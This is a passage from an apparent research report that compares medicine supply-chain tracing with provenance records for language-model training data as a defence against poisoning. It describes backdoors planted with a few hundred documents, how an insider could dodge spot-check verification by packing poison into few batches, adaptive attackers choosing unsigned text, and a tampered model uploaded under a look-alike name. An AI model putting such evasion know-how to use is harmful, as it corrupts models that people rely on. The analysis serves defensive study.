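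The developer could still declare one batch and train on another. To catch this, the program repeats a random 1% of updates with the declared batch and compares the results. It chooses which updates to repeat only after recording them, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. On the largest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma report that it caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time when the amount was large enough for effective poisoning.

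Those tests spread the altered data evenly over the run, however. If each update has a 1% chance of a repeat, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is

1 − 0.99^k

An insider who hid one poisoned document in each of 250 batches would face a 92% chance of discovery. Putting ten documents in each of 25 batches would lower the chance to 22%, and putting all 250 in a single batch would lower it to 1%. It is unclear whether a single batch would create a backdoor, but a developer worried about this could repeat more updates. Repeating 10% of them would raise the chance of discovering the 25-batch attack from 22% to 93%, but would take more compute.

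The other weak point is the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for the program's intended use, a public leaderboard of academic models, but it is harder to justify for a large laboratory with skilled engineers and a strong motive to cheat.

### Proofs that reveal no secrets

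Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine. Such a proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that every training update was computed correctly from data and parameters the developer fixed in advance.

These proofs are still slow. According to Liu and Sharma, *zkDL*, which its 2023 paper presents as the first system of its kind for deep learning, takes a little under a second per update for 10 million parameters. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds per update even when training only a small add-on to a language model, although checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge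 verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which presents a design that Liu and Sharma describe as a formal sketch using dedicated hardware. The proofs also face a commercial obstacle because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, they hide the data and the model but generally not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

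*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of the computation by not proving the training steps. An authority, such as a hospital's data office, signs a description of a dataset, and the system proves a mathematical connection between that signed description and the changes in the model's parameters. The team tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 800 medical questions. Generating a proof took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop in the main benchmarks, although the paper's comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds.

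ZKPROV could help a hospital show that it had an approved dataset, but it does not rule out training on 250 extra documents. In the paper's security analysis, a forgery is a proof based on a description that the authority never signed. This definition does not cover a developer who has a properly signed description but trains on other data. The mathematical connection also appears to hold for any change in the parameters, whatever caused it.

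| Method | Largest model in the tests | Reported cost | Would it reveal 250 undeclared documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% more computing | Almost certainly not |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | Probably, if spread over many batches |
| Namazi and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, or 122 seconds, per proof | No |

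### Catching an insider

Suppose an engineer at a model developer wants to plant a backdoor and waits until the corpus has been signed. The engineer then alters the program that feeds documents to the model so that it adds 250 extra documents. Every source record is still genuine, and the corpus on disk still matches its signed hash. If the developer also records every training update, the engineer must either list the extra documents, whose hashes match nothing in the corpus, or leave them out and risk that someone who repeats the recorded updates gets a different model.

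An engineer could also wait until the run ends, train the model a little longer on poisoned text, and release that version. The released parameters would then not match the last fingerprint in the chain. Or the engineer could train the model on a few genuine but slanted documents a hundred times each. Source records would not reveal this, because the recorded source of each document is correct. An auditor could detect it by comparing the batches with a signed list of how often each document should appear.

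An engineer who knows the company's filters has the easier option of posting poisoned data on public websites before the crawl. None of these records would expose it, because it would be part of the declared data.

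## Missing records and false alarms

Hashes, signatures and training logs protect only the documents that have them, and a failed check is weak evidence of poisoning if unpoisoned documents often fail too. Medicine regulators have had trouble with both missing records and false alarms, even though they know every company in the trade and can require them all to keep records.

### Fourteen years to trace every package

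When the US Congress passed the DSCSA in 2013, it gave the medicine trade ten years to start tracing individual packages electronically. The requirement took effect on November 27, 2023, but FDA had already announced that it would not enforce it for another year. More postponements followed:

| FDA's decision | Who got more time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Everyone | November 27, 2024 |
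| June 2024 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2026 |
| October 2024 | Manufacturers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Wholesalers | August 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Larger pharmacies | November 27, 2025 |
| August 2026 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2027 |

The three 2025 deadlines held, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*. If the final remaining deadline also holds, full coverage will have taken fourteen years.

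Connecting the companies' computers was not enough. In its exemption notice of October 9, 2024, FDA attributed the postponement to missing and wrong data, which companies could not correct without delaying deliveries, including some of medicines in short supply. FDA therefore let companies that had at least tried to connect leave package numbers out of their sales records. If a manufacturer used the exemption for a bottle, every later owner could use it too. A gap at the start of a dataset's record would similarly carry over to later owners' records.

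*Final DSCSA Implementation Survey Narrative Results* (2024) reports a mid-2024 survey of companies by the Partnership for DSCSA Governance, an industry body. Only 8% of wholesalers routinely received complete package data from more than 80% of their suppliers, and more than half received it from 40% of suppliers or fewer. Yet 58% of the manufacturers said they were sending complete data to at least 95% of their customers. According to the Partnership, the figures differ because the best-prepared manufacturers were the most likely to answer, while wholesalers were describing all their suppliers. Around the same time, some large pharmacy companies and health systems were getting only 20 to 30% of the data files they expected, according to *What does FDA's Small Dispenser Exemption really mean?* (2024), a post by NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards.

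The extra time apparently helped. The share of pharmacies that received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 39% in June 2025 to 70% in September (Partnership for DSCSA Governance, *FDA-PDG Town Hall*, 2025). But 30 pharmacies answered in June and 73 in September, so some of the rise may come from a change in which pharmacies answered. Wholesalers were further along. *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported a median accuracy of 98.5% for the package-level data that members of the wholesalers' trade association exchanged in June.

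Even if the whole market did as well as the median wholesaler, about 67 million packages a year, or 1.5% of some 4.5 billion, would have missing or wrong data. At the town hall, some pharmacies reported that such gaps had delayed up to tens of thousands of prescriptions.

Some errors arise because goods and the data about them take different routes. In a drop shipment, a wholesaler sells the medicine but the manufacturer sends it straight to the pharmacy. The data file may then never arrive, or may carry the wrong order number. A dataset maker who distributes text in one file and its sources in another risks the same mismatch.

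Pharmacies whose owner employs 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians may never have to meet the DSCSA's full requirements. The law requires FDA to assess whether they can afford the software and equipment and fit them into their work. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that FDA must then consider other ways to comply, including waivers for economic hardship. These pharmacies still have to buy from authorized companies, and in April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, a business that could not show it had done so. The gardener with the page on apple trees is in a similar position to these small pharmacies, except that no law requires a gardener to keep records.

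### Pharmacies that are connected but do not scan

By March 2024, all but six of the European Union's more than 116,000 pharmacies were connected to the European Medicines Verification System (EMVS), according to figures the European Commission cites. Yet in September 2023, 26% of packs were leaving the system without anyone decommissioning them, which breaks EU law.

Queirós, reporting for the organisation that runs the central hub, writes in *EMVO and EMVS Update* that the gap had shrunk to about 10% by December 2025. That would be about a billion of the roughly 10 billion packs that Mjaanes counts each year. The rules had then been in force for nearly seven years, though Greece and Italy, which already had their own systems, had been allowed to join later. Greece joined in 2025 and Italy in 2026, a year after its deadline.

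A record can be missing even when a pharmacist scanned the pack. In Ireland, some pharmacists scanned packs in the software's "verify" mode instead of its "supply" mode, so the software checked the number but never marked it as used, according to *FMD in Ireland* (Mac Namee, 2023). Hospital pharmacies find it slow to scan large deliveries pack by pack, and an EU expert group suggested in 2018 that they use a single code for many packs from the same source.

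Other pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they deliberately skipped the scan because it set off too many alerts, most of which they thought were false, and because the delays annoyed patients. False alarms were therefore one reason records were missing.

### Millions of alerts and eleven confirmed cases

The organisations behind the EMVS aim for an alert rate below 0.05%. Queirós gives the December 2025 rate as 0.08%, but the number of alerts this represents depends on the total used to calculate the rate.

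PSI, the Irish pharmacy regulator, defines the alert rate in *Falsified Medicines Directive* (2023) as the number of alerts set off by pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers divided by the number of scans they make. This excludes manufacturers' own transactions and scans of Irish packs abroad. Fimvo (2026), which runs Finland's system, describes its rate of 0.01% as one alert per 10,000 verifications. Both rates are therefore shares of scans, and the same pack can be scanned more than once.

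Queirós counts about 14 billion transactions a year across the network but does not say how many are scans by pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers. A lower estimate assumes a single scan for each of the roughly 9 billion packs that users decommission:

14 billion × 0.0008 = 11.2 million alerts

9 billion × 0.0008 = 7.2 million alerts

Users of the system therefore probably see 7 to 11 million alerts a year. Between 2019 and the Commission's July 2024 report, the European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed falsifications of medicines authorized for the whole EU, about two a year.

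The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A single confirmed case can involve many packs, the count leaves out medicines that only one country authorized, and the Commission accepts that some fakes may have gone undetected. Even so, almost all alerts must be false. Adding national cases probably wouldn't change the comparison much. German pharmacists' own drug commission received 10 reports of suspected tampering or falsification in 2024, when German pharmacies dispensed about 1.4 billion packs, according to ABDA's *Faktenblatt Arzneimittelkontrollen Apotheken*.

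The system is still useful, because a counterfeiter who expects a scan may never try to sell to a pharmacy. The Commission believes the rules keep fakes in illegal channels, where investigators have found most of them. It is hard to tell how much scanning contributes, though, because every national authority that answered the consultants' survey said its legal supply chain had been safe before the rules began.

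### What sets off a false alert

Seven months after the launch in 2019, about 3% of scans gave a false alert, according to GMP Compliance's *Track & Trace*. TraceLink's *European Union Regulatory Updates* gives an overall rate of 0.18% by February 2022, but the hub's operator changed its method of calculation in 2021, which may account for part of the fall.

The main causes have stayed the same. If a manufacturer forgets to upload a batch or uploads it with a mistake, every pack in the batch will fail. A badly configured scanner can garble a valid code, as a Caps Lock setting did in the Czech Republic. Pharmacists also scan packs that someone has already decommissioned.

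Those double scans are the most awkward kind, because a copied serial number would also produce them. Hospitals often decommission packs on delivery and later lend some to a pharmacy, which scans them again. By 2023 this lending caused many of the avoidable alerts in Irish pharmacies. Finland partly solved the problem of double scans by raising an alert only after three scans at the same location. This probably sacrificed little security, because a fake with a copied number would more likely be scanned at a different location. Borrowed packs are harder to deal with because they are also scanned at a different location.

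For years, many countries let pharmacists dispense packs that had failed the check. The organisations behind the EMVS had asked for this, warning that with 3% of scans failing, up to 2,000 products might run short. RAPS quotes their advice to keep dispensing such packs until false alerts had fallen at least a hundredfold. IPU's *FMD End of ‘Use & Learn’* explains that pharmacists in Ireland had to scan packs but could dispense them whatever the result. Ireland ended this in May 2022. Six EU countries still allowed pharmacists to dispense flagged packs in March 2024.

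Once Irish pharmacists had to find the cause of each alert before supplying the pack, they scanned more and set off fewer alerts. By spring 2023 their alert rate was about 0.05%, compared with 0.17% across Europe, and in April 60% of Irish pharmacies had no alerts. Finland's rate in 2025 was lower still, with about 45 alerts nationwide from about 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, which is few enough for people to investigate.

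### One billion documents and 250 poisoned ones

Suppose a developer checks a billion documents, honest ones fail at the EU's target rate of 0.05%, and an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents. Suppose also that every poisoned document fails the check, which is generous, because poison that was on the page before the crawl would pass. The developer gets 500,000 false alerts and 250 real ones:

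250 ÷ (250 + 500,000) ≈ 0.05%

Only about one alert in 2,000 is real. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alert would need about four years of full-time work to check them all, and would have to recognise the poison on sight. Finland's rate would still produce 100,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, no more than one honest document in four million could trigger a false alert.

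However, a developer can delete all 500,250 flagged documents without finding out which were poisoned, and lose only about one document in 2,000. A pharmacist lacks this option because withholding a pack may leave a patient without treatment. False alarms therefore matter much less for text than one would expect from the ratio, provided that few honest documents fail.

That condition doesn't always hold. In the old image list that Carlini and colleagues examined, 62% of the images still online failed the check. Failures also cluster. If a small newspaper misconfigures its signing software, every article it publishes could fail, and a language with few online publishers might lose much of its text even if the overall failure rate is tiny.

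Automatically deleting pages that don't match their signed records also gives attackers a way to remove legitimate pages from the corpus. If the signed record covers the whole page, a new comment breaks the match, so someone could get a gardener's advice deleted by commenting "nice trees" under it. A developer could avoid this by relying on a signature for the article alone, or by falling back on an older copy that still matches.

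Deleting the documents that fail the checks doesn't show whether somebody attacked the corpus. To find out, it makes sense to sort the alerts by cause before anyone reads a document. Half a million failures might come from a few dozen faulty programs, and fixing those would leave few enough failures to investigate. The developer could still miss an insider's changes if they fell within a batch that was failing for an innocent reason.

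### Attackers can choose the text without records

Checking part of a corpus works well against an attacker who doesn't know or care which part is checked. Suppose a share *c* of the documents have records, and the checks remove every poisoned document among them. If an attacker plants *n* documents at random, about *n*(1 − *c*) of them will reach the training data. But an attacker who can tell which documents have records will plant all *n* among the rest, and all of them will get through.

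If the attack needs 250 documents, as in the gibberish experiment, the two attackers have to plant these numbers:

| Share of corpus with records | Random attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 250 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 74% (EU packs in September 2023) | about 960 | 250 |
| 90% (EU packs in December 2025) | 2,500 | 250 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 250 |

Raising coverage from zero to 99% gives no protection against an adaptive attacker if the developer keeps using the remaining 1% as before. Most attackers could adapt because signatures on web pages are public, so anyone can see which sites lack them.

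The protection comes from treating documents without records differently. If the developer keeps only a random tenth of them, the adaptive attacker has to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through, whatever the value of *c*. Based on Graf and colleagues' simulation, the attacker would then have to post comments on about 65,000 pages instead of 6,500. If the developer excludes all documents without records, the attacker has to get poison into documents that have them, for example by posting comments on a signed page.

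Coverage still matters, because it determines how much text the developer has to give up:

| Share with records | Text left after keeping a tenth of the rest | Text left after excluding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% |

At 90% coverage, a developer could afford to be strict. At 5%, strictness would ruin most corpora.

The loss may be smaller than the table suggests, since developers discard most web text anyway. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web documents after deduplication and used about a third as many in the final mix. If a third of the 9.7 billion had records, and those documents were as good and varied as the rest, the team could have filled the mix from them alone.

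Even if documents without records aren't excluded, partial records narrow the search for poison. If 90% of a billion documents have records and the attacker poisons only documents without them, all 250 poisoned documents are among the other 100 million. A reviewer who can recognise the poison would then need a random sample of about 1.2 million documents, instead of 12 million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is still far too many to read, but an automatic filter could apply stricter thresholds to just that tenth of the corpus and discard much less good text than if it applied them to the whole corpus.

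### How much web text has records now

A crawler operator can keep records for every page from the moment of collection, because one organisation makes them all. Common Crawl already stores a hash with each page, although it uses the weaker SHA-1. Evidence of who published a page depends on millions of site owners, and very few pages appear to have it.

No public count of web pages with checkable origin records seems to exist, but Helme's count of domain records gives a rough upper limit for one method, signed exchanges. They need a type of domain record that only about 5% of the top million sites have. Most of those sites use the record for ordinary certificates, so probably only a small fraction of them sign their pages. C2PA manifests for text are too new to have spread widely. For the web as a whole, *c* is probably close to zero, and a developer who excluded pages without checkable records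 would have hardly any web text left.

Records for finished datasets are more common but often incomplete. *Google Dataset Search by the Numbers* (2020) found that only 34% of the datasets indexed by Google's search engine for data had any license information, and 44% had a download link. By March 2020, 37% of the web addresses that had described a dataset in June 2019 had lost the description or gone offline. These figures are old and cover every kind of dataset, but they show that voluntary records can disappear within months.

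In a later audit of language-model data, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources and licenses of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. On popular hosting sites, they found licenses missing in more than 70% of cases and error rates above 50%. A license is not a custody record, but a mistake about it can get a user sued, so if hosts and uploaders get even that wrong, there is little reason to trust what they enter about a dataset's origin. Nobody could correct the records of billions of web pages by hand, as experts can for 1,858 datasets.

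### Lots, packages and disclosure laws

Governments have begun to require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets.

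How much these laws could help against poisoning depends on how detailed the records are, as it did for medicines. Thousands of bottles may share a lot number. If a counterfeiter prints a real lot number on a fake, a record of lots will show nothing wrong, but a check of serial numbers can reveal that the manufacturer never made that bottle. Moving from tracking lots to tracking individual packages was the slow part in the United States.

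| Level of detail | Medicine | Training text | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole product line | Name and strength | "Web pages, collected 2020 to 2025" | California |
| Group | Lot | Named dataset or web domain | EU, in part |
| Single item | Package with serial number | Document with address and hash | Neither |

AB 2013 requires a developer to give a high-level summary of its datasets, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, any cleaning, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. A developer could describe the source of several billion documents largely as "publicly available web pages."

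The EU template goes further by requiring developers to name their large public datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If an attacker scattered 250 documents over 250 small sites, those sites would almost certainly be among the domains that developers don't have to name. For the domains that are listed, the summary doesn't show which pages the developer used or what they contained when they were scraped.

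Legislators wrote both laws for purposes other than preventing poisoning, such as helping copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, so it would be unfair to call either one a failed defense. Publishing an address and hash for every document would raise objections about trade secrets. Medicine tracing offers a compromise. US companies don't publish their package-level records but must produce them when an official investigating a suspect product asks. A similar rule would require AI developers to keep a record of every document and show it to an investigator on request, while the public summary stayed as short as it is now.

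## False records, and genuine records on bad goods

Most of the missing records and false alarms in medicine tracing come from delays and mistakes. Fraud is harder to detect because criminals can supply complete records that look right. They have invented sales histories, refilled genuine bottles, copied serial numbers from genuine packs, and written invoices for stolen stock. Each method has a counterpart in attacks on training data, though some of those attacks are still hypothetical.

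### An invented sales history

In 2021 Gilead Sciences, which makes the HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy, sued Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler, and several of its suppliers. The suit grew to cover 140 companies and individuals in 13 states. Gilead alleged that they had sold pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth more than $250 million, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients*, an advocacy group's summary of the case.

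At the time, every seller still had to hand over a pedigree. Gilead Sciences (2021) alleged in its complaint that the pedigrees for these bottles were false, many of them obviously so. Gilead sells its HIV medicines to only sixteen US distributors and publishes their names, yet many pedigrees began with a sale to some other company. More careful forgers named one of the sixteen, so only Gilead or that distributor could tell that the sale had never happened.

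Some pedigrees contained impossible dates. *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (Sunkara, 2021), a sworn statement by a quality director at Gilead, describes one that listed Gilead's sale of a bottle in August 2019, from a lot Gilead made that December. Another listed a sale by Gilead in January 2021, from a lot that had sold out the previous August.

Safe Chain also gave out two different pedigrees for the same bottle. When it sold the bottle to a Maryland pharmacy in January 2021, the pedigree showed a sale from Gilead straight to a supplier that Gilead had never dealt with. When Gilead asked about the bottle, Safe Chain sent a pedigree with an authorized distributor inserted at the start. The dates stored in the two files show that Safe Chain created the second one six weeks after the sale. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* quotes Brosius,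 who marketed the bottles, joking "just fill in whatever info you want" in a message about other disputed pedigrees.

A pharmacist in Texas caught one forgery by questioning a low price. According to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Pharmacists and the DSCSA are already protecting patients* (2022), a wholesaler he had never heard of offered him an HIV medicine for less than he usually paid. The rest of this account comes from The Medicine Maker. The pedigree listed AmerisourceBergen, his regular wholesaler, as an earlier owner. AmerisourceBergen had told him that his buying group already got its best price, so he sent it the pedigree, the invoice and the serial numbers and asked why somebody else was paying less. It checked its records and found that the bottles had never been in its warehouse. The pharmacist set them aside and got his money back.

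Both accounts come from an advocacy group that supports the tracing law, and neither names the pharmacist. But he used a good method, which was to ask a company named in the record whether the record was true.

Someone could fake a dataset's history in much the same way, by presenting a corpus as filtered text from a particular Common Crawl release when some of its documents came from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have reported a case of this in pretraining data. A developer could check for it as the pharmacist did, and more easily, because anyone can look up a page in Common Crawl's archive without asking a supplier to search its files.

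Propagandists in a Russian campaign known as Doppelganger copied the design of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel, put the copies at similar web addresses and filled them with false articles. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains linked to the campaign. A dataset maker who took the publisher's name from one of these pages would wrongly record the newspaper as the source, but could notice the error by also recording the domain.

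### Genuine bottles with the wrong tablets

Schemes like this one start with people who buy medicine from HIV patients, on the street or through apps such as Grindr, and sometimes buy the empty bottles too. Some of the bottles that reached pharmacies still held HIV medicine. Gilead alleged that counterfeiters had filled others with different tablets and covered the openings with copies of the foil seal. The most common substitute was quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and one patient who took it could not speak or walk.

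Patients found many of these fakes by opening the bottle and noticing the wrong tablets. At least one pharmacy had inspected the seal before dispensing and seen nothing wrong. Gilead's quality department then investigated eight bottles and concluded that all were counterfeit. In several of them, a laboratory found traces of two seals or two adhesives, one of which didn't match Gilead's.

Checking the serial number with Gilead might not have exposed a refilled bottle, because the number was genuine. An EU-style scan would have been a better defense, because the first pharmacy to dispense the bottle would have marked its number as used.

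For training data, the counterpart is a reputable page with hostile text on it. The text may be a planted comment, a case Graf and colleagues measured in a simulation. It may also be a whole article. In 2020 the security company FireEye described a campaign it called Ghostwriter, in which hackers broke into real news sites in eastern Europe and planted false articles, sometimes in place of genuine ones. The hackers meant to mislead human readers, but a crawler that arrived before the staff noticed would have saved a false article from a real newspaper's domain.

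A refilled bottle changes after the factory has sealed it, so a perfect seal would reveal the fraud. But in the Ghostwriter cases, the newspaper's own server delivered the false article, so a hash or even the newspaper's signature would have been valid. Fake documents also can't be caught the way the patients caught fakes, because nobody opens the documents one by one before a model learns from them.

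### What the courts decided

Gilead and the federal government have largely won so far. In 2023 Judge Ann Donnelly kept asset freezes in place. IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023) quotes her on the "made-up pedigrees" that hid purchases from patients. Safe Chain agreed in February 2024 to pay Gilead $2.7 million. Its owners, brothers Charles and Patrick Boyd, also consented to the permanent injunction in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024).

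A jury convicted the Boyds in October 2025 of conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation, among other crimes. In March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, they had paid $92.8 million for more than 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021. Their compliance director testified that they had ignored the concerns she repeatedly raised. Brosius pleaded guilty and received 97 months in prison. The Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the Boyds' case as under appeal.

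The long prison sentences had more to do with money than with false paperwork. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) notes that the wire fraud counts carried the heaviest penalties and that the size of the loss was the biggest factor. It also criticizes the government for taking three years after Gilead's suit to bring charges. The false pedigrees were evidence against the Boyds, but they helped only after somebody had investigated.

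The case is a test of the older records. When Safe Chain sold these bottles, a pedigree had to identify the lot but not the individual package, and electronic package-level records would not be required for years. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Gilead's case against an alleged $250-million counterfeiting ring* (2022) noted that most penalties under the DSCSA were on hold until 2023. Package-level records would have made forgery riskier, because Gilead could have compared every serial number with its own sales.

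However, the same reform abolished pedigrees, so a pharmacist who accepts a similar offer today receives only the record of the latest sale. That record might not name AmerisourceBergen, in which case the pharmacist would have to request an investigation to find the contradiction that the Texan noticed.

Another lawsuit may show how well the newer rules work. In April 2026 Gilead sued ten pharmacies and 15 individuals, alleging that they had diverted HIV medicines and sold them to other pharmacies through online marketplaces. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Pain Relief Rx, et al* (2026) reports that a cooperating pharmacist bought the suspect bottles between December 2025 and March 2026, when only small pharmacies were still exempt from some of the package-level requirements. In May a judge temporarily barred two pharmacies in Queens from selling HIV medicines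 under Gilead's name, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Pain Relief Rx, Inc. et al* (2026). Gilead has yet to prove its allegations at trial.

### Serial numbers copied from genuine packs

In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had found fake pens labeled as Ozempic, a diabetes medicine also used for weight loss. The fakes had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When companies scanned the fakes, the EU's database showed the serial numbers as inactive, which alerted them to a possible fake. Fimea, the Finnish regulator, confirms in *European Medicines Agency warns about falsified Ozempic products* that checks of the packs' safety features led to the discovery.

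The fakes had already passed through legitimate businesses. The MHRA, the British regulator, traced the UK pens to legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany (*Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK*, 2023). It accounted for all the UK pens and found that none had reached a UK patient. A laboratory test found that suspect pens contained a type of insulin instead of semaglutide, the drug in real Ozempic (EDQM, *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*). Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't need it.

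Scanning had also caught a fake in June 2019, four months after the EU rules took effect. Dutch News' *Counterfeit cancer drug Avastin identified at Dutch drug wholesalers* (2019) reported that the new system had identified four boxes with forged Bulgarian labels. These two cases are good evidence that the EMVS stops some fakes, even though almost all of its alerts are false. But the numbers copied onto the Ozempic were already inactive, and fakes with active numbers could have passed.

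A copied hash or signature fails on any other text, so someone attacking training data would need to steal the signing key. Such thefts have happened outside AI. In 2022 hackers stole software-signing certificates from the chipmaker Nvidia, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's programs. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a group based in China had used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations. One of the victims, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion through unusual entries in its access logs.

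Nobody appears to have reported a poisoned dataset signed with a stolen key. That may only be because so few publishers sign datasets or web text that attackers have had no reason to steal a key.

### Stolen medicine with new invoices

In early 2014 thieves were raiding Italian hospitals for medicines about three times a week. *Operation Volcano*, a report by the Italian medicines agency (AIFA) and four other European regulators, describes the route by which much of the stock returned to the legal market. A criminal network set up fake wholesalers in countries such as Hungary, Latvia and Cyprus. These companies issued invoices to licensed wholesalers in Italy, which received the stolen goods and exported them to other EU countries. The medicines had probably never left Italy when the fake wholesalers invoiced for them.

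Later buyers saw a licensed Italian seller and apparently asked nothing more. EU guidelines told wholesalers to check only the company they were buying from, so one licensed company willing to accept the invoices could make the goods look legitimate.

On March 31, 2014, a German distributor inspected vials of the cancer medicine Herceptin from a British wholesaler and found that the batch numbers on some vials differed from those on the boxes. Some of the powder had turned partly liquid, and somebody seemed to have opened and closed some of the vials. AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, had been collecting the batch numbers of stolen medicines since 2013, and one of the numbers on the Herceptin matched medicine stolen from a truck.

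EMA's *Stolen vials of medicine in Italy* reports that more than 80 medicines were involved and describes a recall that began that August. EMA knew of no patients harmed. The network's sales reached at least 17 EU countries, according to AIFA (2019). By July 2015 Italian police had arrested more than 60 people, regional authorities had suspended three companies' licenses for three months, and Malta had revoked another. AIFA counted no hospital thefts from June 2014, but La Sicilia's *They were stealing life-saving cancer drugs* (2026) reports new arrests over cancer medicines stolen from a hospital in Naples.

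This happened five years before the EU began scanning packs, so it is weak evidence about the present system. Hospitals now often decommission packs on arrival, so a later buyer who scanned a stolen pack would get an alert.

An expired web domain can likewise make bad text appear to come from a reputable source. The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a popular technology site, closed in 2015. 404 Media reported that a new owner revived it in 2024 with machine-rewritten articles under the names of former staff. The motive was probably advertising income, and nobody has suggested that the owner wanted to poison a model. But a developer who had rated the domain by its earlier work would have wrongly trusted the new articles.

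Dataset hosts can play the role of the licensed wholesaler. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model instead of a dataset. Mithril altered an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to the popular hosting site Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Anyone who checked only that the file came from Hugging Face would have accepted it.

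Bad material can also spread through a trusted dataset without an attacker. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used image list, and its maintainers withdrew it. The links accurately recorded where the images were. The spread of a poisoned text corpus through a reputable host remains hypothetical, but developers already copy datasets from one another, and each new copy can make the text look better established. Resale can do the same for counterfeit medicine. In 2002, a counterfeiter relabeled weak vials of the anemia medicine Epogen as a much stronger dose. The Medicine Maker reports that the vials passed through one respectable wholesaler after another until the company that had first sold them bought them back as genuine.

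### Propaganda with accurate records

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through web content may not have required any forgery. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which led researchers at the American Sunlight Project to suggest in 2025 that the sites were really aimed at AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread, they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

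Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and cited sites linked to the Kremlin in 8%. They argue that this happens mainly when people ask about subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither shows that the articles changed a model during pretraining.

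The volume is still large enough that it could matter for pretraining. If a training mix kept about one web document in eighty, as Olmo 3's did, 45,000 of the 3.6 million articles would remain, compared with the 250 documents that created the gibberish backdoor. The real number would probably be much lower, because deduplication removes repeated articles and the English filter removes most articles in other languages. Slanted articles are also a different kind of poison from documents that plant a trigger.

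A custody record would help here because it would be correct, so a developer who had identified the network could remove every document from its domains. Removal becomes harder once other people repeat the material. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found about 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If an editor bases a sentence on one of those articles, the sentence enters the corpus from Wikipedia, and blocking the network's domains won't remove it.

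### What better cryptography would stop

If every company in 2020 had had to sign each sale with its own key and enter it in an append-only log, a supplier could still have typed an authorized distributor's name into a pedigree, but it couldn't have produced the distributor's signature. Safe Chain also couldn't have backdated its second version of a pedigree, because the log would have recorded when each version appeared.

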